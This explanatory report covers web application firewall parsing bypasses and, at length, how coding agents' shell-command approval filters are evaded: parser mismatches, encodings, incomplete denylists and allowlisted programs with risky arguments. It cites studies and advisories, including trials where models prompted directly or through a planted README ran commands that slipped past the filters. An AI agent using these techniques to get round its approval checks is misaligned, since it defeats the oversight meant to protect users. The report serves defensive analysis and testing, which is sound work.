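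The last step prevented successes from being overcounted. Most of the firewalls failed open, in the terms used for network monitors, letting malformed requests through because they could not parse them. Counting every such request as a success could have classed more than half of the altered requests as successes. Many were too damaged for any application to read, and the applications' own parsers rejected them.

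The fuzzer generated 373,670 requests. Akhavani and colleagues then discarded every successful request that contained more alterations than it needed, which left 1,207 unique bypasses.

| Format | Unique bypasses | Classes of alteration | Firewalls that handle the format |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSON | 557 | 5 | all five |
| Multipart | 351 | 12 | all five |
| XML | 299 | 7 | Cloudflare and ModSecurity |

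None of the bypasses worked against AWS WAF, although the paper's abstract lists it among the five firewalls in a way that suggests some did. Every framework accepted at least one bypass. The total of 1,207 overstates the number of separate flaws because Akhavani and colleagues counted bypasses for each pair of firewall and framework. Dividing that total by 373,670 doesn't give a success rate, because it leaves out redundant successes.

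These are parsing failures. The attack text was in plain view, so better decoding would not have helped. The firewalls' signatures already recognised it in an ordinary request, but the firewalls did not apply them to the right part of these requests. In the paper's opening example, the top of a multipart request gives two conflicting separators. The firewall uses one, finds a harmless field and overlooks the rest. The framework supports an older feature of the standard, so it uses the other and finds the field that contains the attack.

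A few classes of alteration involve encoding, such as damaging the label that declares a part's character encoding. Even in these, the fuzzer changed the label and left the attack text unchanged.

The tests measured whether attack text reached the application's data, not whether the attack succeeded. The text would not harm an application that treats all input as untrusted. The firewalls ran either an old version (3.0) of the OWASP Core Rule Set (CRS), a free collection of signatures on which many firewalls base their own, or similar default rules. Akhavani and colleagues argue that the choice of rules made little difference because the firewalls misread the requests before applying any rules.

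To find out whether the multipart bypasses matter on sites that don't normally use that format, the researchers collected 100 "forgot password" pages from popular websites and excluded about half, for reasons such as language. More than two-thirds of the remaining sites used a simpler form format, and only two used multipart. When the researchers converted the simpler requests to multipart, over 90% of the sites responded as before. An attacker can therefore often choose the format that the firewall handles worst. The sample covers only about 50 sites and one type of page, and the researchers sent no attack text to any of them.

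### Vendor responses and later fixes

Akhavani and colleagues reported the bypasses to the vendors before publishing. Google classified the report as a high-priority "insecure by default" flaw and paid a reward. Cloudflare confirmed the bypasses and said it was working on a fix. ModSecurity acknowledged all the bypasses reported in version 3.3 of the rule set. Microsoft acknowledged those that affected version 3.0, its previous default. It was already replacing that version with a newer set, which it said was not vulnerable.

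Microsoft's answer seems to conflict with the argument that the rules made little difference, but both can be right if some of the newer rules check the structure of a request. For example, a rule that blocks any request with a malformed separator stops the bypass without repairing the parser.

Structural rules can also be faulty. In January 2026, OWASP CRS's *CVE-2026-21876* (2026) disclosed a fault in a rule that checks the character encodings declared in a multipart request. Each part can declare its own encoding, and a firewall that assumes a different one may not recognise the text. According to Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-21876* (2026), the first half of the rule goes through the parts and saves each encoding it finds, overwriting the previous one. The second half then checks only the saved value, which comes from the last part. An acceptable encoding at the end of the request therefore hid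 a forbidden one earlier on.

The flaw had existed since the rule's introduction, and OWASP CRS rated its severity 9.3 out of 10. Versions 4.22.0 and 3.3.8 correct it. OWASP CRS credits the discovery to a researcher who goes by some0ne, so the fix is not evidence that vendors had acted on WAFFLED. The firewall divided the request into the right parts but checked only one of them, so the flaw is not a parsing mismatch either.

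### HTTP-Normalizer

Akhavani and colleagues also built a defence called HTTP-Normalizer. It sits in front of the firewall and normalises multipart requests, as the traffic normaliser did with packets.

1. It separates the request's headers from its body and checks whether the headers declare a multipart format.
2. It parses the body with a strict parser, which a tool generated from the formal grammar in the internet standards.
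3. If a necessary component is malformed or relies on a feature that the standards have since deprecated, it rejects the request.
4. Otherwise it stores the content in a data structure that has places only for the necessary components. Optional and deprecated features have nowhere to go, so they disappear at this point.
5. It writes a new request from that structure and forwards it to the firewall.

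In the paper's example, the original request has odd capitalisation, tabs instead of spaces, an unnecessary pair of quotation marks and an extra line ending. The rewritten request has the same content in a uniform format.

Because of the fourth step, HTTP-Normalizer forwards only the parts of a request that fit the structure. The structure cannot hold a malformed request, so the output is never malformed. This makes the design stronger than a program that removes known tricks from a request, which would forward any trick its author did not anticipate. The firewall and the application can still have bugs, but they no longer have to interpret irregular requests.

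Akhavani and colleagues tested HTTP-Normalizer on 63 bypasses from the 12 multipart classes. It rejected 55 (87%) and rewrote the other 8, which Cloudflare's firewall then blocked. How often such strictness would block legitimate requests depends on how many of them are irregular. The normaliser accepted every valid request taken from the test suites of three existing programs, but real browsers and old client software may send less regular requests than those suites contain.

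The normaliser handles only multipart requests, so it does not address the 856 bypasses in JSON and XML, and the sample covered fewer than a fifth of the multipart ones. Akhavani and colleagues built it as a proof of concept and published no measurements of its speed. They chose not to run the fuzzer against it, reasoning that any request that got past the normaliser would not be among the bypasses they had found, so the firewall would block it. This is weaker evidence than a direct test, because it assumes that a few hours of fuzzing had found every bypass and that rewriting a request could not create a new one.

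They also point to AWS WAF as a sign that a firewall can parse strictly enough to prevent these bypasses. Its perfect score does show that a firewall can block all of them, but the result would be more persuasive with a false-alarm rate, since a firewall that blocked every unusual request would score the same.

### Encoded text in an agent's commands

An agent's commands also contain encodings, most commonly quotation marks. The shell removes these before it passes an argument to a program, so `cat notes.txt` and `cat "notes.txt"` display the same file, but a rule that compares raw text may match only one of them. A filter has to split the line into commands before it removes the quotation marks, just as it has to split a web address at its slashes before decoding it. Otherwise, it would mistake `coffee` for a second command in `echo "tea && coffee"`, which only prints a phrase.

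The Latin letter a and a Cyrillic letter look the same in most fonts, but Unicode treats them as distinct characters, and no standard normalisation merges them. This rarely causes trouble in the shell, because a program name containing the Cyrillic letter usually matches no program. Lookalike characters are more likely to deceive a person. If the agent proposes to download from an address that resembles a trusted one, an allow rule for the real address correctly fails to match and the filter escalates the command, but the user may then approve it after a glance.

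The stronger normalisation forms merge some variants, such as full-width East Asian letters and their ordinary equivalents. If a tool applies such a form after the filter has checked the text, it creates the weakness described in CWE-180. Always applying the form in the filter is not safe either, since Whistler warns against using these forms blindly on text where the distinctions carry meaning. Plain ASCII, the basic set of English letters, digits and punctuation, is the same in every normalisation form. A filter could therefore escalate only commands that contain other characters, though this would burden users who name their files in Japanese or Greek.

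Arguments can also contain text in an encoding that the shell ignores but the program decodes. For example, a tool that fetches web pages accepts percent-encoded addresses, so a filter with rules about addresses should decode them exactly as that tool does. This is feasible for one tool with a published format, but it becomes harder with each layer of encoding. An argument may contain an address that contains JSON, and each layer has its own decoding rules.

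However many encodings a filter can decode, it can be evaded if the agent is allowed to run a program that does its own decoding. A Python script can reverse the letters of its input, look them up in a table, or decrypt them with a key that it downloads while running. The filter checks the script's name and arguments, but the decoded text does not exist until the script runs. Recognising common encodings catches careless cases, but the script's author can always invent a new one. A more sophisticated filter cannot predict the result in every case either, because Alan Turing's work in the 1930s implies that no procedure can determine, for every possible program, what that program will eventually do.

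In its advice on double decoding, MITRE more generally recommends against basing decisions on a resource's name when the resource can have other names. For an agent, this favours checking the file or address a program opens at the moment the program opens it. A filter that reads only the command can instead escalate any program capable of arbitrary decoding, which for a coding agent includes the language interpreters and test runners it uses most.

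## When the filter and the shell parse a command differently

Before a shell starts a program, it divides the line into commands, replaces parts of the text, and opens files. A filter with its own parser has to predict the results of these steps.

### From a line of text to a running program

*Shell Operation*, a page in GNU's Bash manual, lists the steps the shell follows to read and run a command. An example command is `grep "tea" $DIR/*.txt > found.txt`, which searches a folder's text files for the word "tea" and saves the matching lines in `found.txt`. Suppose the variable `DIR` holds the word `notes`, and the `notes` folder contains `a.txt` and `b.txt`.

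1. Bash reads the line.
2. It breaks the line into words and operators, following its rules on quotation marks. The words here are `grep`, `"tea"`, `$DIR/*.txt` and `found.txt`, and the operator is `>`. In this step Bash also replaces aliases, which are abbreviations that a user has defined.
3. It parses the words and operators into commands. This line contains one command with a redirection, an instruction to send output to a file.
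4. It expands the words. `$DIR/*.txt` becomes `notes/*.txt` and then the two file names `notes/a.txt` and `notes/b.txt`. Bash also removes the quotation marks around `tea`.
5. It carries out the redirection. It opens `found.txt`, erases any earlier contents, and drops the operator and the file name from the list of arguments.
6. It starts grep with the arguments `tea`, `notes/a.txt` and `notes/b.txt`.
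7. It waits for grep to finish and records whether it succeeded.

A filter that skips any of the middle steps will misclassify some commands. For example, a filter that ignores redirection would classify this line as a harmless search, even though the line also overwrites `found.txt`.

Expansion is the hardest step to predict because its result depends on the state of the machine. Ramey, who maintains Bash, describes it in *The Bourne-Again Shell* as a series of stages, each of which may change the words before passing them on. After replacing a variable with its value, Bash splits the result at each separator, normally a space. If `DIR` held `my notes`, grep would look for a file called `my` as well as the files in `notes`. A command can also change the list of separators, which is stored in a variable.

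Some expansions run programs. In `echo "Today is $(date)"`, the shell first runs `date` and inserts its output into the sentence. This is called command substitution, and it works inside double quotation marks but not single ones. A filter that treats everything in quotation marks as plain text would find only `echo` in this line, though the shell also runs `date`.

The shell has to interpret even the program's name. According to Ramey, Bash checks whether the name belongs to a function or a built-in command, and otherwise searches the folders listed in the variable `PATH`. Changing `PATH` can make the same name start a different program.

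### Why the shell's grammar is hard to copy

Most programming languages have a written grammar from which standard tools can generate a parser, but the shell existed before its grammar was written. Ramey cites a remark by Tom Duff, who wrote another shell, that nobody really knows the original Bourne shell's grammar. The committee for POSIX, the standard for Unix-like systems, eventually published a grammar, but its members were still debating obscure quoting cases twenty years later.

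A word's meaning also depends on its position. The word `for` begins a loop at the start of a command, but in `echo for` it is only text to print. Bash's parser and the component that splits text into words therefore have to exchange information as they work. Ramey writes that the function that finds the end of a command substitution "knows an uncomfortable amount of shell syntax" and took a while to get right.

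*Morbig*, a paper on a parser for checking shell scripts without running them, reached similar conclusions from outside the Bash project. Its conclusions are that the shell's designers intended parsing and execution to alternate, that the published grammar is ambiguous, and that regular expressions cannot specify how to recognise the shell's words. Its parser covers a realistic subset of the language.

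In *Parsing Posix [S]hell*, a talk about Morbig, Regis-Gianas states that parsing shell scripts without running them is undecidable, meaning that no procedure gives the right answer for every script. Aliases are one reason. A script can run a program and, depending on the result, make some word an alias for `for`, so a later line with that word could be a loop or a syntax error. Bash ignores aliases by default when another program starts it to run a single command, so this case should be rare for agents, but other state-dependent features such as variables are common.

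A developer could avoid writing a parser by taking one from a real shell. *Executable formal semantics for the POSIX shell* (2019), which presents a precise model of the shell's behaviour, uses the parser from dash, the default `/bin/sh` on Debian and Ubuntu. That parser lacked common extensions to the POSIX language and mishandled multibyte characters. A filter for an agent that runs Bash would need the parser from the same version of Bash, since its maintainer, Chet Ramey, acknowledges having made some incompatible changes over the years.

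### The parsers that agents use

Agent developers have mostly chosen one of three approaches.

A regular expression is a pattern that describes a set of strings. Developers can quickly write one to search for semicolons or the names of dangerous programs, but it does not pair each opening quotation mark or bracket with the one that closes it. They can add patterns that hide quoted text before the search, but each added pattern is another guess about the shell's rules.

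A tokeniser splits a line into words and operators. It usually handles ordinary quotation marks, keeping `"tea && coffee"` as one word. But its output is a flat list, so the filter still has to work out which words are program names and whether one command is nested inside another.

A full parser builds a syntax tree that labels every command, argument and redirection and represents nested commands as branches. The filter can then go through every command, including the nested ones. Five of the eight products in Li's study use tree-sitter-bash, a Bash grammar for the parsing library tree-sitter. Text editors use tree-sitter to colour code while a programmer types, so it produces a tree even from unfinished or invalid text and marks the parts it could not interpret. A filter needs to check for those marks and stop if it finds any.

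Microsoft's code editor VS Code uses the same grammar to decide which of an agent's terminal commands may run without approval. The editor's *Manage approvals and permissions* page warns that the grammar may not identify every command in a line. VS Code also applies the Bash grammar to commands for zsh and fish, two shells with different syntax. The page calls automatic approval "a best-effort convenience, not a security boundary" and recommends a sandbox or a container when prompt injection is a concern.

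### How ParseGap tests a filter

Since Li defines a false approval by a command's effects, ParseGap uses Bash as the reference.

1. The test starts in a Linux container without network access, with a fresh copy of a small project.
2. It passes a command to the vendor's own checking code, which Li did not modify or rewrite, and records the decision.
3. It gives the same command to Bash 5.2 in the container.
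4. It records every program that starts, compares the project's files before and after, and checks selected locations outside the project for changes.
5. If the filter allowed the command and the recorded effects break the policy, the test counts a false approval.

Li assembled six suites of commands and kept the 4,174 cases that had a prohibited effect when Bash ran them. One suite systematically combined features of the shell's grammar, another was generated by random mutation, and a third repeated demonstrations from published advisories. The other three used attack templates, the less obvious functions of ordinary programs, and changes to project files. The eight products tested were Roo Code, Cline, Continue, OpenCode, Gemini CLI, Qwen Code, Mistral Vibe and OpenAI's Codex CLI, in versions from November 2026 or the last versions available. Li left out closed-source products whose terms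 prohibit automated testing.

To confirm the results in complete products, Li had the language models GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash operate the agents with restriction rules switched on. The prohibited effect occurred in 32 of 33 trials with GPT-5.6 Luna and 24 of 33 with DeepSeek. In six of the nine DeepSeek trials where it did not occur, the model issued no shell command. The filters blocked the intended command in only two of the 66 trials. In separate control trials, every filter correctly blocked or allowed simple commands, so the filters were working.

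Li obtained these high rates by directly asking the models to run commands already known to pass the filters, so the rates do not estimate how often real attacks succeed. In a smaller test on OpenCode and Roo Code, Li instead put the instructions in a project's README file, as an attacker might. The effect occurred in all nine trials with GPT-5.6 Luna but only three of nine with DeepSeek's model.

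### Where the two interpretations diverge

Li sorts false approvals by the boundary at which the filter's interpretation of a command differs from its execution. A command can belong to more than one category.

- **Parse:** the filter and Bash disagree about where a command ends or which words it contains, and the filter allows the line because of that disagreement.
- **Program arguments:** they agree on the command, but the program does something prohibited because of its arguments, its environment variables or a redirection.
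- **Confinement:** the command has a prohibited effect that the user's chosen sandbox would have prevented, because the filter's decision changed the sandbox settings.

Li traced the failures to 17 root causes, counting different inputs as one cause when they exposed the same fault in the code. Seven are differences between parsers, and products with each of the three kinds of parser had at least one of these. Five concern arguments, environment variables or redirections, two concern confinement or a built-in danger check, and one is a fault in rule precedence. The remaining two are permissive defaults that the vendors had documented.

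Li also counted 171 public security advisories from July 2025 to October 2026 about ways to bypass shell approval. Of these, 58 concerned ten mainstream agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and GitHub Copilot, and the other 113 concerned a single open-source agent, OpenClaw. These figures cover every kind of bypass, so they do not show how common parsing faults are. They are also a poor basis for ranking products, because a project that attracts many researchers and publishes every fix will have more advisories than one that fixes faults quietly.

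### Results on unusual syntax

The table gives Li's results for the two suites that vary syntax most. The first has 405 combinations of shell features and the second has 2,685 mutated commands. A lower rate is better in both. The last column gives the share of 161 harmless read-only commands that each filter escalated.

| Product | Parser | False approvals, combined features | False approvals, mutated commands | Harmless commands escalated |
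|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roo Code | tokeniser with rewriting | 55.8% | 28.0% | 2.5% |
| Qwen Code | tree-sitter-bash | 54.6% | 30.4% | 1.9% |
| Cline | regular expressions and tokens | 44.0% | 48.7% | 0% |
| Gemini CLI | tree-sitter-bash | 4.0% | 6.9% | 3.7% |
| OpenCode | tree-sitter-bash | 3.7% | 10.3% | 2.5% |
| Continue | hand-written syntax tree | 3.7% | 3.9% | 11.2% |
| Codex CLI | tree-sitter-bash | 3.0% | 3.6% | 23.0% |
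| Mistral Vibe | tree-sitter-bash | 1.5% | 3.9% | 17.4% |

On commands that combined features, Roo Code wrongly allowed more than half and Mistral Vibe about one in 70. Every product that builds a syntax tree, except Qwen Code, wrongly allowed at most 4%, while the two that rely on a tokeniser or regular expressions wrongly allowed more than 40%. Continue's result suggests that a careful hand-written parser can do as well as the popular library.

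Qwen Code uses the same grammar as Mistral Vibe but approved about 36 times as many of these commands. Li attributes Qwen Code's high rates on two other suites to the precedence fault, which lets later code overrule what the parser finds. That fault may explain this result too.

These rates therefore measure whole filters, not only their parsers. Four products left some redirections unchecked, for example, and a suite full of unusual syntax contains many redirections. The rules also affect the rates. When Li replaced the read-only policy with a broad allowlist and a set of deny rules, Gemini CLI approved 28.8% of the mutated commands, up from 6.9%, and Mistral Vibe approved 11.2%, up from 3.9%, although neither parser had changed. Cline has no allowlist to configure, so it could not use the same policy as the others and its figures are less comparable.

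On commands that combine features, Gemini CLI and OpenCode wrongly approved only slightly more than Codex CLI and Mistral Vibe did, and they escalated far fewer harmless commands. The gap between the two pairs is wider on the mutated commands. Li chose all of these commands to be difficult, so a filter that fails on half of them may still handle nearly all of an agent's everyday commands correctly, though that accuracy matters less when an attacker can choose the command.

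### Parsing faults that vendors have fixed

Published advisories describe similar faults in products already in use. NVD's *CVE-2025-54131* (2025) describes one in the code editor Cursor, whose allowlist did not check commands nested inside other commands. The fault affected only users who had switched from approving every command to using an allowlist. Cursor's developers fixed it in version 1.3.

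Claude Code has had several of these parsing errors. In August 2025, OSV's *GHSA-x56v-x2h6-7j34* (2025) reported one that let a command run without the usual prompt (CVE-2025-54795), which Anthropic fixed in version 1.0.20. In September, OSV's *GHSA-qxfv-fcpc-w36x* (2025) reported another with the same effect (CVE-2025-58764), fixed in version 1.0.105. GitLab's *CVE-2025-66032* (2025) covers errors in the check that classifies commands as read-only, involving how the shell separates words and how programs interpret short options. This advisory appeared in December 2025, but Anthropic had released the fix in version 1.0.93, before the September advisory came out.

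According to all three Claude Code advisories, an attacker would first need to get untrusted text into what the model reads, as in any prompt injection.

The same kind of flaw can appear in one product after another vendor has fixed it in its own. In March 2026, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-29783* (2026) described a flaw in GitHub Copilot CLI, which classified some commands as read-only even though a variable expansion in them ran a hidden command. GitHub fixed it in version 0.0.423. In October, an advisory reported the same kind of flaw in Mistral Vibe. According to KIberblick's *Coding-Agenten* (2026), an article on a German AI news site, version 2.25.4 contained the fix and had been available since 12 September. Li later found a different parsing flaw in version 3.1.4.

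Li's replay of advisory demonstrations also suggests that vendors do not consistently test for faults found in other products. Every product still allowed at least two of the 33 active demonstrations, and Cline and Qwen Code each allowed 21. Roo Code's maintainers archived the project in May 2026, so known flaws in its filter will not be fixed.

### What a better parser leaves unresolved

Moving from regular expressions to a syntax tree removes many errors, because the filter no longer needs a separate pattern for every kind of quoting or nesting. Sharing a well-tested grammar also saves each vendor from repeating the others' mistakes, but any fault in the grammar then affects every product that uses it. Li found that a single defect in tree-sitter-bash made both Mistral Vibe and Gemini CLI miss a command.

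This dependence makes some safeguards less independent than they appear. A vendor may add deny rules, checks on particular programs and restrictions on file locations, but if they all work from the same parse tree, they all miss a command that the tree omits. However, fixing a shared grammar can protect every product that adopts the new version, while a fault in a private parser must be found and fixed separately.

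Even a flawless parser could not resolve the parts of a command that depend on the machine's state. The filter could look up a variable's value, but an earlier command on the same line may change it before the shell uses it. Every filter in Li's study also parsed some commands correctly but allowed them even though their arguments made an apparently read-only program write files or start another program.

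### Escalating commands that the filter cannot parse

Defenders of text-based filters can reply that a parser does not have to handle the whole shell language. If the filter allows only commands it can fully parse and escalates the rest, gaps in the parser cause extra prompts instead of false approvals.

According to OpenAI's *Rules*, Codex CLI splits a line into separate commands only if the line consists of plain words joined by `&&`, `||`, `;` or `|`. It then checks each command against the rules and applies the strictest result. If the line contains a variable, a wildcard, a redirection, a substitution or a loop, Codex treats the whole line as one call to the shell, so a rule for a specific program such as `git add` does not match it. But if the user has a rule allowing the shell itself, that rule allows the line whatever it contains.

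*A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a still stricter filter, which controls how agents launch jobs on shared supercomputers. It refuses any launch with unmatched quotation marks, an unrecognised option, commands nested too deeply, or an argument containing an expansion it cannot resolve. It also refuses changes to `PATH` and other variables that affect which program or library a name refers to. Sites can run the filter in a mode that measures in advance how many refusals the parser's gaps will cause. This strictness suits a launcher with a limited set of known options better than a developer's shell, where people use hundreds of programs.

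*CARE* (2026), a system that checks agents' shell commands in several stages, denies a command that fails to parse if it also contains a word from a list of high-risk words. This avoids blocking every harmless command with odd syntax, but the protection then depends on the list, since an unparsable command without a listed word does not trigger the denial.

How often a fully strict filter holds up harmless steps depends on the commands agents normally write. In recorded runs of coding agents on real software projects, Li identified 456 steps that only read files or other information. Codex CLI's filter would have approved 73% of them automatically. The rest would have required a person to review them or the agent to write a different command. They would also be harder than usual to review, since commands that a parser can't handle tend to be hard for people to read.

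This approach works only if the parser detects its own errors. A badly written filter might treat a semicolon as an ordinary character. Given `echo tea; npm test`, Bash would print `tea` and then run the tests, but the filter would find one command, `echo`, with the arguments `tea;`, `npm` and `test`. Because that is a valid parse, the filter would report no error and escalate nothing. A rule against `npm` would not help either, because the filter would treat `npm` as text to print.

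A real product is unlikely to make so obvious a mistake, but the defect Li found in tree-sitter-bash had the same consequence. Escalating parse errors does not help when the parser returns a wrong result without an error. Permitting only plain words and four operators, rather than all of Bash, reduces this risk because it leaves less syntax for the filter and the shell to parse differently. Developers can also search for such errors before release by running large numbers of generated commands through both the filter and the shell, as ParseGap does. This method finds only the disagreements that its test commands trigger, so developers would need to repeat it with new commands and after every change to the parser or the shell.

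## Why command names are unreliable signatures

A filter can split a command line exactly as the shell does and still make the wrong decision, because a program's name is a poor guide to what the program will do. A denylist of names has gaps because many programs can produce the same effect. Since a program can also do different things depending on its arguments, an allowlist of names permits more than its author intended.

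Write E(*p*, *a*) for the effects of running program *p* with arguments *a*. For a prohibited effect *e*, let P(*e*) be the set of all programs on the machine that can produce it with some arguments:

P(*e*) = { *p* : *e* ∈ E(*p*, *a*) for some *a* }

- A denylist of names D blocks *e* completely only if it contains all of P(*e*).
- An allowlist of names A rules out *e* only if it contains nothing from P(*e*).

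Whoever writes a denylist has to know about every program on the machine. Writing an allowlist is a much smaller job because it requires knowing only the listed programs, but that includes knowing everything those programs can do.

### Cursor's denylist

The code editor Cursor used to let users run its agent without approval prompts, except for commands on a denylist. In July 2025, a user called tumeden reported in a Cursor forum post, *Agent Bypasses Denylist*, that the agent had run npm even though npm was on the list. The agent's command set an environment variable before naming npm, and the filter apparently did not recognise npm in that position.

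No attacker was involved, and the variable looks like an ordinary server setting. This is a single report, and tumeden did not know how to reproduce the problem. A filter that skips variable settings at the start of a command, as Claude Code's deny rules do, would have caught this one.

The same month, the trade news site Information Security Buzz reported that researchers at the security company Backslash had found four ways to bypass the denylist. Cursor first replied that users could have blocked them by listing more commands, including the shells themselves. The researchers answered that no list could be long enough, because every listed command has infinitely many unlisted equivalents.

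Cursor then confirmed that it would retire the denylist. Its *Changelog* entry for version 1.3 lists "removing denylist (in favor of allowlists)" as a security improvement. The same version also fixed the allowlist, which had failed to check nested commands. Cursor now describes all its settings for running commands without a prompt, including the allowlist, as "best-effort guardrails rather than a hard security boundary".

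A filter can convert several names for one command to a single name before it applies its rules. Claude Code does this for PowerShell, Microsoft's shell, where many commands have short aliases. According to Anthropic, a rule for the full name also matches the common aliases, regardless of case. This conversion does not help when a different program has the same effect.

### How much real denylists miss

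In *One Goal, Many Commands*, Chen and Lin (2026) measured how often denylists overlook such programs. They collected 1,709 denylists from public GitHub projects, with 13,332 rules for Claude Code, OpenCode and Codex. The study covered seven file operations: reading, writing, creating, deleting, copying, changing permissions and changing ownership.

Chen and Lin assumed that if a list blocked at least one command that performed an operation, the list's author wanted to prevent that operation. They then searched a standard Debian Linux system for unlisted commands that performed the same operation, and ran each one to confirm that it did. They also assumed that the filter matched its rules flawlessly, so none of the gaps they found came from parsing errors.

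Depending on the operation, between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists that targeted it missed at least one other command for it. Lists from the most popular projects were the most complete for four of the seven operations, but the omission rate stayed above 44% in every group. Chen and Lin also found an omission in a list that Anthropic maintains for Claude Code's auto mode, and reported it to the company.

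These figures could be too high, because an author who blocks one deletion command may have wanted to stop only that command, in which case the list is not missing anything. They could also be too low, because a language model proposed the alternatives and probably missed some.

An attacker who can read the denylist needs to find only one command missing from it, and many projects publish their denylists with their code. An agent that makes a mistake usually writes the most common form of a command, which even an incomplete list may catch. In Li's control trials, for example, the filters blocked simple forbidden commands. A short denylist can therefore be useful against accidents but offers little protection against prompt injection.

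To block file reading fully, a rule author would have to add an average of 217 commands to a list. Blocking file writing and file creation would take nearly 100 additions each, deletion 54, and permission changes three. These counts are for a default Debian installation. A developer's machine usually has more programs, and the number grows as the developer installs others. Blocking every program that can read a file would also stop an agent from doing most of its work, so the author would have to write rules about particular files for each program.

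Chen and Lin give two reasons for the omissions. One is that the people who wrote the lists didn't know about some of the programs. For every operation except deletion, less widely installed programs were more likely to be missing from the lists. This fits the explanation, though some list writers may have known about a rare program and not bothered to include it.

The other proposed reason is that authors deliberately leave out programs with several uses because they need the harmless ones. Programs that could perform more than one of the seven operations got past a median of 664 lists, against 281 for those that could perform only one. Deliberate omission is plausible, but this comparison is weak evidence for it because the count covers all seven operations together, so a program with several abilities would score higher even if authors omitted programs at random.

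Chen and Lin also tested whether rule authors overlook programs whose abilities are hard to discover, and rejected the idea. Of the programs whose short usage guide mentions an operation, 40.1% were confirmed gaps, compared with 5.7% of the others. This test has a similar weakness, because a program whose guide mentions deleting files can almost certainly delete files, while most of the others cannot. The first group would therefore contain more gaps regardless of what the rule authors knew.

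### Three policies on the same attacks

Li ran the same attack commands through eight coding agents' filters under three policies. The first was an allowlist of file-inspection programs and a few read-only git commands. The second had a shorter allowlist of 11 entries and deny rules for a handful of programs. The third had a broad allowlist and deny rules for ten programs, including programs that delete files, download data, change permissions or start a shell. In OpenCode, the broad allowlist permitted every command the deny rules did not match.

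The table gives the share of 968 commands, which Li built from attack templates, that each filter allowed.

| Product | Read-only allowlist | Short allowlist and deny rules | Broad allowlist and deny rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Code | 43.3% | 42.5% | 87.0% |
| Roo Code | 45.9% | 45.0% | 70.4% |
| Cline | 42.7% | 42.7% | 42.7% |
| OpenCode | 9.3% | 8.5% | 36.4% |
| Gemini CLI | 4.2% | 3.4% | 22.3% |
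| Mistral Vibe | 0.9% | 0.6% | 7.4% |
| Codex CLI | 2.1% | 1.2% | 7.2% |
| Continue | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |

With the broad allowlist, false approvals rose in six of the eight products. In Gemini CLI, the rate rose from 4.2% to 22.3%. Rates in Cline and Continue stayed the same because their rules are fixed, not because a denylist worked. Cline has no allowlist to configure, and Continue relies on a built-in classifier.

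Every additional approval came from the broader allowlist, because deny rules can only withdraw approval, and here they failed to do so. The middle column supports this explanation, since the rates with a short allowlist were slightly lower than under the read-only policy, although the shorter list may account for some of that difference. Deny rules can therefore be a useful addition to a narrow allowlist, but they are a poor substitute for one.

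Some of the rise also reflects the policies' different purposes. Li applied the read-only standard to all three columns, so a command that creates a file in the project always counts as a false approval, even though a developer who chooses a broad allowlist may be happy for the agent to create files. The last column shows how often the broad policy allows actions that a read-only policy should stop, not how often it fails by its own standard.

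OpenCode still stopped nearly two-thirds of the attacks under the broad policy, probably because many of them used a program on the denylist. An attacker who knew the list would avoid those programs.

Missing entries are also easier to discover in an allowlist than in a denylist. If an allowlist lacks a harmless command, the user gets a prompt and can add a rule, whereas nobody notices that a denylist lacks a harmful command until an agent runs it. The drawback of an allowlist is the number of prompts.

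### When permitted programs do more than expected

An allowlist has the opposite problem if its author judges a program by its usual job. For example, `find` searches for files, but it also has an option that deletes whatever it finds. An author who thinks of it as a search tool may allow it without restrictions.

Li tested this with 55 commands based on programs' manual pages. Each used only programs that the read-only allowlist permits, and the filters and Bash agreed on where each command began and ended. The prohibited effects came from features of three kinds:

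- **Arguments that write files.** Many programs that normally print their results can save them to a file instead, which may overwrite something.
- **Arguments that start other programs.** Some programs accept the name of a helper to run, or have a small scripting language that can run commands.
- **Settings.** An environment variable set at the start of a command can make a program write a log or load a different configuration.

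These features are documented and have ordinary uses, so the programs' maintainers have no reason to remove them.

Every filter approved some of the commands. In 18 of the 55 cases, the prohibited effect was that the permitted program started another one.

| Product | Approved, of 55 | Approved, of the 18 that start another program |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | 9 | not recorded |
| Mistral Vibe | 20 | 7 |
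| Codex CLI | 39 | 8 |
| Gemini CLI | 41 | 10 |
| OpenCode | 41 | 10 |
| Roo Code | 41 | 10 |
| Cline | 44 | 16 |
| Qwen Code | 47 | 12 |

Good parsing gave little protection here. Codex CLI wrongly allowed 3% of the commands that combined unusual shell features, but 71% of these. It is cautious about complicated syntax, but these commands can consist entirely of plain words. It also asked users to approve more harmless commands than any other product in the study.

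Mistral Vibe's developers anticipated this problem and wrote 15 guards, each of which checks one program for risky arguments, along with a check on file locations. These probably explain why Mistral Vibe approved about half as many commands as Codex CLI, but it still approved 20. A guard that looks for known risky options is a denylist inside an allowlist, and its author can overlook a risky option as easily as a risky program.

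In the live trials, Qwen Code's filter did recognise a file-writing argument. It treats some shell commands that write files as if the agent had used its file-editing tool, and applies the user's editing rules to them. This stopped one such command in two trials, one with each of the models Li used. These were the only trials in which a filter blocked the intended command as written. A rule about edits can cover many programs without naming them, but only if the filter's developer has worked out which of their arguments write files.

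### Claude Code's handling of risky arguments

Claude Code's built-in set of read-only commands includes `find`, `grep`, `cat` and read-only forms of git, and Anthropic documents several exceptions to it. In Manual mode, Claude Code asks for approval in these cases, among others:

- `find` has an action that deletes files, writes files or runs another program. A rule that allows `find` in general does not remove this prompt.
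- A program with options that write files or run commands, such as `sort` or git, appears with an unquoted wildcard. The shell replaces the wildcard with file names, and the program could mistake one of those names for an option.
- `ps`, which lists running programs, has an argument that could make it print environment variables, where developers often keep passwords.
- A line changes to another folder and then runs git, because git can automatically run scripts from that folder.

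The last case shows that two harmless commands can have a risky effect together, which a list of names cannot express.

Claude Code also limits what users can approve in advance. To approve a particular deletion with `find`, a user has to write the entire command as a rule. This does not work if the command contains an asterisk, because Claude Code treats the asterisk as a wildcard. Similar limits apply to programs such as `watch`, which run another command repeatedly.

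Some programs that run other programs are not covered. For example, a rule for `docker exec`, which runs a command inside a container, matches any command that follows it. Anthropic advises users to write a separate rule for each inner command they want to approve.

These checks need regular additions. Claude Code has recognised some forms of the risky `ps` argument only since version 2.1.290, and one of the 2025 advisories concerned short options that its read-only check misinterpreted. Li did not test Claude Code, so the results on the 55 commands do not show how complete its checks are.

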